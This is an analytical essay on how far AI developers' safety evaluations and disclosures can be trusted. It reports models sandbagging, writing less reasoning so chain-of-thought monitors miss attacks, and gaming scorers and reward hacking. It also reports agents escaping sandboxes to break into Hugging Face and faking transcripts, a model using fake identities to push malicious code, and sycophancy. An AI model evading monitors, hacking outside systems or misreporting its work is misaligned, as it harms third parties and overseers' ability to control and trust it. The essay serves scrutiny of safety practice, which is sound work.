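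A strict panel would lower every company's grades, but strictness alone cannot explain why Anthropic receives a C+ and xAI an F. Researchers outside the panel also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can form their own view. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so no one else can recalculate the results without the most outspoken members' grades. Publishing the grades without names would largely solve this.

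The reviewers' opinions probably matter most for existential safety, where grades depend on how great they think the danger is and which research they expect to help. One reviewer rejected interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer who expected alignment to be fairly easy might have given the same research a B. Still, the low grades are consistent with statements by some insiders, including Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

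Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. It said its customers decide how to adapt and use its models and can build in the controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are public. But Mistral could have published a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy and answered the survey while keeping its models open, and it did none of these. A bank can add controls to an open model to protect its customers, but this does not stop a criminal from downloading the same model and using it without them.

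The index may also be a poor guide to Chinese companies, which work under binding rules and make fewer voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law but lets each decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying it. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's rules rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

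### An accusation under California's new law

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken its own framework came within six weeks of California's AI safety law taking effect. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. A watchdog then claimed that OpenAI had violated the law, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

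The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models at this level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had obeyed the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had given this interpretation in the system card it published with the model. Based on its tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, the company said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

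Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Encode's founder is on the institute's panel. The Midas Project added that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently, and argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before releasing the new model.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI released the model with cybersecurity safeguards that it described as its most comprehensive yet, including automated monitoring and a system that reserves advanced capabilities for trusted users. These safeguards protect mainly against people who misuse a model, but the complaint is about a model that misbehaves by itself.

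The critics' best argument is that OpenAI explained how it read its own framework only in the system card, when a strict reading would have been inconvenient. If the company thought the framework was unclear, it could have amended it beforehand, as California's law allows. The timing does not prove a violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as one. In February the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars.

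An earlier case was simpler but happened before the law applied. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although Stelling's team says the company had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results.

Both accusations were possible because the companies had made fairly specific promises, so the number of accusations against a company is a poor measure of how careless it is. The law may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because precise promises are easier to break and breaking them is now more expensive.

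## What tests by developers and outsiders can show

OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project relied on indirect tests of how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own. Developers base many of their safety claims on tests like these, which they often design, run and report themselves.

To support a safety claim with an evaluation, a developer names a threat, tests whether the model could carry it out, compares the result with a threshold and decides what to do. OpenAI followed these steps with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. The threat was an AI that could break into well-protected computer systems by itself. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without advice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had a working attack after 29 hours and had adapted it to the browser's official release after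 12 more. It also broke the defences of an operating system within 12 hours. The threshold was the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company decided that Astra was its first model to reach it. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards even while only OpenAI's staff could use it.

A single success in a test is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that it is safe is much harder, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a different request.

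### Where the reasoning can fail

Testers try to draw out a model's full ability by giving it software tools and many attempts, or by using a version that its developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI still describes its capability results as a lower bound. A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When the company also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

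Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks from a popular benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without shortcuts such as looking up published solutions. Stern instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%. When a company is deciding whether a model needs safeguards, an inflated score is less dangerous than one that is too low, but it makes the test a poor measure of how fast the danger is growing.

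Some test results are inconclusive, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. Its models passed most of them, but answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing one. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial and found those results ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that stronger models appear before they finish.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. It set the threshold at 80%, the share of questions for which experts' most common answer was right. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many questions. Counting each refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure and kept its strong biological safeguards. This was the cautious choice, but a company that wanted the opposite conclusion could have reported the 63%.

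Companies have even more discretion over thresholds. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to set three of them. On the fourth test, which measures how well a model predicts the behaviour of altered viruses used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6, so it would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI was also replacing two of its three earlier tests. It had a good reason to drop at least one, because unfinished models had found a clue to the answer in the test's setup. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is improving its tests or looking for easier ones.

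Finally, models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well in actual use. Models can also misjudge what a test is for. Forkast describes a test by Apollo Research, a lab that looks for deception in AI, in which a model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of its attempts to game it.

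### OpenAI's figures for Astra

Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. The share of attacks that got through was therefore about four fifths lower for Astra. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, since the system card gives margins of error of 88% to 94% for Astra and 54% to 64% for Sol, about what 350 requests would produce.

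The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Half of them also came from automated attackers whose prompts OpenAI could have used to train Astra, while the other half came from an attacker it had kept out of training. On a separate test drawn from real chats about cybersecurity, Astra's average safety score was slightly lower than Sol's, at 0.970 out of 1 compared with 0.983.

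The 91.5% refusal rate is for the model alone, without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds for the public, so it understates the protection that attackers face. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again, and OpenAI can ban a user who keeps trying. A high refusal rate therefore matters mainly as one of several protections. Neither the announcement nor the system card gives a refusal rate below which OpenAI would have held Astra back, so the last two steps, the threshold and the decision, depend on the company's judgement.

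The second figure measured how often a model misbehaves without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in the same benchmark and added an easier target in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

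A result of zero is more reassuring the more runs it is based on. OpenAI reported percentages, but one of them can be used to work out a minimum number of runs. When the company repeated the test later in September, Sol solved its assigned task honestly in 0.3% of runs. One success in fewer than 286 runs would have rounded to 0.4% or more, so Sol must have had at least 286. Astra probably had a similar number.

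If a model attacks with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no attacks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a simple rule for a test with no failures:

highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence ≈ 3 / n

For 286 runs, the limit is about 1%. Astra's true rate on this test could be zero, or it could be one attack in 200 runs. To rule out a rate of one in a million, OpenAI would need about 3 million runs without an attack. Even a rate of 1% would be far below Sol's 56%, so the test is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation, but much weaker evidence that Astra is safe.

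The announcement included charts of two tests in which Astra never broke the rules. The system card added a third, in which models received a warning or were denied access during ordinary office work. Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI says that most of these situations were low-stakes and that its other safeguards would probably stop many of the attempts. Six days after the release, it added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

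In a broader check using the 54,000 replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously bad behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model wrote that it might be in a test. But the monitor judged behaviour by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's written reasoning is less incriminating than Sol's. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would account for some of the apparent improvement.

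### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra another kind of cybersecurity test. Other AI models simulated a computer network on which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Earlier attempts at the task had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the task. In some cases it offered malicious code to a simulated open-source project or invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 2 of 500 runs.

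AISI's 12% is far above the 1% upper limit that follows from OpenAI's zero. The results are compatible because the 3/n rule covers only more runs of the same test. It doesn't cover changes in the situation, which are the larger risk when a company releases a model to millions of people. AISI notes that Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and that the result is less worrying if Astra attacks only networks that really are simulated. But models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that the systems were simulated.

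Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.015%. Apollo says these low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days and the model showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. More runs would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the model's awareness of being tested.

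Outside testers also checked safeguards against misuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. Some of its answers to the other 17% may have contained little useful help. In OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, which used different prompts, the model's responses scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in files or web pages could make Astra take harmful actions. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27% for Sol.

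| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks on a forbidden target | OpenAI | 55–60% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on outside targets in a simulated network | AISI | Not reported | 12% |
| Falsified data in simulated research | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | SecureBio | 66% | 83% |
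| Harmful actions caused by hidden instructions, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27% | 8.5% |

Astra did better than Sol on all three outside tests in the table that covered both models, so OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better is credible. But AISI found that Astra was also better able to hide its reasoning. It followed instructions about what to write in its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, and its reasoning was more compressed. Astra's failure rates in the table range from zero to nearly a fifth, depending on who wrote the test and what it measured, so no single percentage describes how safe the model is.

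OpenAI judged its model Astra more dangerous than an outside test alone would have suggested. The security company Irregular found that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still declared the model Critical based on its own experts' results, and that rating obliged it to add safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited the lack of a successful attack on a hardened target in Irregular's test.

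### Comparing developers on the same tests

System cards are a poor way to compare companies because each developer chooses its own tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing results for models from many developers on the same 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Each model faces 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, and Google's Gemini 4 models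 in 8% to 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The exact ranking at the top means little because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The model could be nearly as honest as Astra or about as bad as the best Gemini 4 model. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is real, at least in these scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic also led the three scorecards that compared companies' promises and policies, so these results are some evidence that their lead extends to how their models behave. But models from the same developer can differ a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 14.1%. The order also changes with the hazard, and Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions.

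In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get prohibited help from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Safeguards therefore stop most casual attackers, but Faisal reports that they weaken under sustained pressure.

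AISI found less difference between the two leading developers in a July 2026 study. It gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and counted a run as cheating if the model tried something outside the permitted scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 down to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), models often failed to admit the cheating afterwards and described it as wrong less than half the time. These models were older than the ones that lead Gray Swan's ranking, so developers may have improved since. Hard hacking tasks also seem to provoke more cheating than ordinary office work.

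### How independent the testers are

Even an honest outside tester can learn too little. Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. AISI also had limited time, and could not complete its tests of whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. AISI was given summaries of Astra's reasoning, but they were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long tasks.

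Access also affected the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI gave four private organisations more information than ordinary users have, including feedback on which safeguard had blocked a request. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated attackers also had access to the model's chain of thought and its internal safety rules, and they had far more computing power than most outsiders could afford. They found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block. If the public had heard only from the outside organisations, Astra's safeguards would have looked stronger than they were.

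Most of the outside results on Astra reached the public through OpenAI's system card. To its credit, the company included AISI's unflattering 12% and Apollo's warning about its own low rates. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI left anything out, and none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise not to interfere with evaluators' reports.

Another concern is that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it worked with OpenAI on testing Astra. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it might still hesitate to embarrass a customer, just as auditors in Gujarat were lenient with the plants that hired them. Publishing the data for each model helps, because others can look for odd results. It would help more if a second organisation repeated some of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

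AISI is a government body, so it does not need developers' fees, but it does need their cooperation to test a model before release. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It is still open to the objection that its staff may give the benefit of the doubt to people with whom they share friends and career prospects, much as Karpf expects embedded evaluators to do. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and few people outside the small field of AI safety have the skills to evaluate models.

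METR's defenders can point out that, according to Forkast, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated, and that Chris Painter of METR openly criticised Anthropic's weaker safety policy. An evaluator allied with a developer would be less likely to do either. But these examples do not show what METR might be unable to detect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to assess the danger from AI agents that they use internally. This is harder than testing a single public model, and more useful because some of the most serious risks could arise before release. Participation was voluntary, so a careless developer could have declined.

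### Common standards for tests

Some of these problems would be less serious if developers had less freedom to choose their own metrics. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Such a system would give "no serious jailbreak" the same meaning in every company's system card.

An industry standards body could improve testing without any scientific breakthrough. It could set the minimum number of runs a test needs before a company can report a result of zero. It could also require developers to set thresholds before they see the results, and to publish every result from an agreed set of tests. Outside testers could be guaranteed a minimum amount of time and access.

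Developers could control a standards body for AI and set its standards at a level they already meet. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme, is a reason for caution. The body would be more credible if outsiders held most of the votes and a regulator could act when a model failed a test. Even then, it could not set standards for things nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a model that can tell when it is being tested would behave as well when it is not.

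### Results that embarrass the developer

Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that staff using a new model had seen failures that its pre-release tests missed, and that the company had paused access to the model. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed as one of the most important facts that monitors could detect less of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

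OpenAI's system card describes an experiment in which the company told Astra to attack the forbidden target from its earlier test. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also mentioned that such a monitor was in use, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every successful attack.

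A model's actions reveal less when the misbehaviour is doing a job badly. When OpenAI asked Astra to underperform on programming tasks, the first layer of the company's monitoring system caught fewer than half of the cases. It caught about 2% when OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection. Astra's control over its written reasoning had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

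These findings weaken the reassurance from some tests that found no problems. AISI found no sabotage when Astra worked on safety research in a simulated company. But OpenAI acknowledges that when a monitor can see only a model's actions, deliberately poor research is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability.

The findings exposed weaknesses in a protection that OpenAI was advertising on the day it released its most capable model, so a developer that cared only about its image would have had good reason to withhold them. Publishing them is therefore better evidence of care than publishing a high refusal rate, and it makes OpenAI's favourable results somewhat more believable. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by publishing them. It released Astra anyway, AISI had independently found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, and a reputation for candour is valuable to a company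 that wants the public to trust its other tests. Outsiders also cannot know how many embarrassing results a developer has chosen not to publish.

The findings also support critics who think the work is inadequate even when it is sincere. OpenAI warned that if later models became harder to monitor in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but the system card does not specify the limit.

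## What incidents and lawsuits reveal

When a safeguard fails outside a planned test, outsiders learn that it can fail but not how often, because nobody has counted the similar occasions when nothing went wrong. What the developer knew beforehand and how it responded may reveal more about its care than the failure itself. On those points, a plaintiff's untested allegation is weaker evidence than a company's damaging admission or a finding by investigators with good access.

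### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

To measure how well its models can hack, OpenAI switches off some safeguards and confines the models to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI calls this a secure environment. The agents (copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves) were supposed to have no direct internet access and no contact with one another.

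Between 8 and 13 July, agents got around these controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, although no person had told them to. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a hacking test that appears to include impossible tasks. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a shared service for downloading software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), training had also rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and they did so more often as one training run went on.

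Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was alerted on 19 July, six days after the break-in, because agents were attacking its own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

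OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the shared service, security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet again. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, even though the company's responders had identified it in June.

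OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ on how much blame it accepts. In the shorter one, it admits a mistake, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it writes only that they "could have", which leaves open whether anyone made a mistake.

OpenAI admits more clearly that it did not run its automated monitors on these tests, though it already used them to read the chain of thought of many models in training. It estimates that its August version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had removed some of its usual safeguards on purpose and left out another, so it relied heavily on the sandbox to contain the agents.

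OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company also locked away the research model and paused some training. These changes address the failures OpenAI described, but the company made them while regulators and the public were watching. Its decisions in June and early July, when it kept the test running or restarted it within days, are better evidence of how it ordinarily acts.

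The July announcement is weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face's investigators had already seen the name of an OpenAI server and would probably have traced the attack. The August reports are stronger evidence, because outsiders could hardly have discovered that staff saw trouble in May. Platformer also points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

### What METR was allowed to examine

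OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those 700 were at most a few per cent of the total. That percentage is a poor guide to what would happen next time because the agents recruited one another, so one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds that would otherwise have stayed within their limits. The setting also matters, since OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in this test when it added the instructions and software that ChatGPT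 customers get.

METR's findings differed from OpenAI's account. OpenAI named looking up solutions online as a main cause of the attack, while METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the records its monitors read.

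However, OpenAI limited the reviewers to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR could therefore give an independent account of what the agents did, but not of why people at OpenAI did not act on the warnings, which matters more for judging the company.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for setting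 restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has by law when it investigates American plane crashes.

Anthropic later agreed to wider terms for METR's investigation of incidents at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

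### A British test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK institute AISI tested the hacking abilities of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave them open internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, but did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The test relied on this training to protect outsiders, though nobody had promised it would be enough.

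In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. The institute's security team had noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week later.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), which leaves one such run among the other 79. With so few runs, Mythos 5's true rate in this setup could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and it could be far lower in ordinary use with safeguards on.

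Responsibility is harder to assign than in OpenAI's case, because the institute designed and ran the test. AISI told The Record that its own choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". It had also set some tasks without an apparent solution, much as ExploitGym's designers had done by accident. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the recent incidents had different causes but shared a failure to monitor the tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment reasonable and its disclosure right, but agreed that the experiment should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

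In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this incident and several of its own to a failure of operational security and two faults in its models, rather than leaving the blame with the institute. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had publicly described both faults in earlier system cards but had not fixed them.

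AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic called the conduct in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

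These findings weaken the excuse that the model believed it was in a game. They also weaken any claim that Anthropic was unusually careless, since Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. The problem may lie largely in training methods that the whole industry uses.

Anthropic's response is mixed evidence of whether its safety work is adequate. In its simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still high. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they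 recognise tests. Anthropic also tightened containment, paused some outside hacking tests and did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release. Pausing a test that might reach strangers is prudent, but it also gave outsiders less chance to check whether the new model had improved.

### Why openness can make a developer look worse

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes:

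incidents disclosed = incidents that happened × share found × share published

In a hypothetical case, a careful developer has 10 incidents, finds 8 of them and publishes all 8. A careless developer has 40, finds 8 and publishes 4. Judged by published incidents alone, the careless developer looks twice as safe, even though it had four times as many incidents.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows that the number of known incidents can depend on how thoroughly a developer looks. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had given it access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts,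 and it found a fourth break-in, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and said it found nothing else as serious.

The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months at Anthropic, which describes itself as especially careful. Yet a company that had searched less thoroughly could truthfully have reported only three cases. Anthropic found the fourth because it was preparing for an outside review, which is a good argument for requiring such reviews.

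METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Without common rules on what to search for and report, companies' totals are harder to compare, and a short list of incidents is weak evidence that a developer is safe.

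### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

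The main legal doubt is whether the AI Act applies at all. It exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The EU's reporting rules also may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

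### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, after the model began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy for its models. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon complained. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

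OpenAI published its main account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their impression. The company released the update despite these doubts and later called this the wrong decision. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check.

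This admission supports the criticism that commercial measures can override caution, since users' approval is close to what a company needs to sell subscriptions. But the testers were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, so the admission does not show that executives ignored a clear warning of danger. A developer with good intentions could make the same mistake if it had precise figures for what users liked and only impressions of what might harm them.

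OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the figures looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and build tests for sycophancy. Restoring the earlier model within days limited the harm and required little sacrifice. OpenAI faced a harder test that August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. After users who missed GPT-4o complained, OpenAI quickly made it available again to paying customers.

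### Lawsuits over deaths

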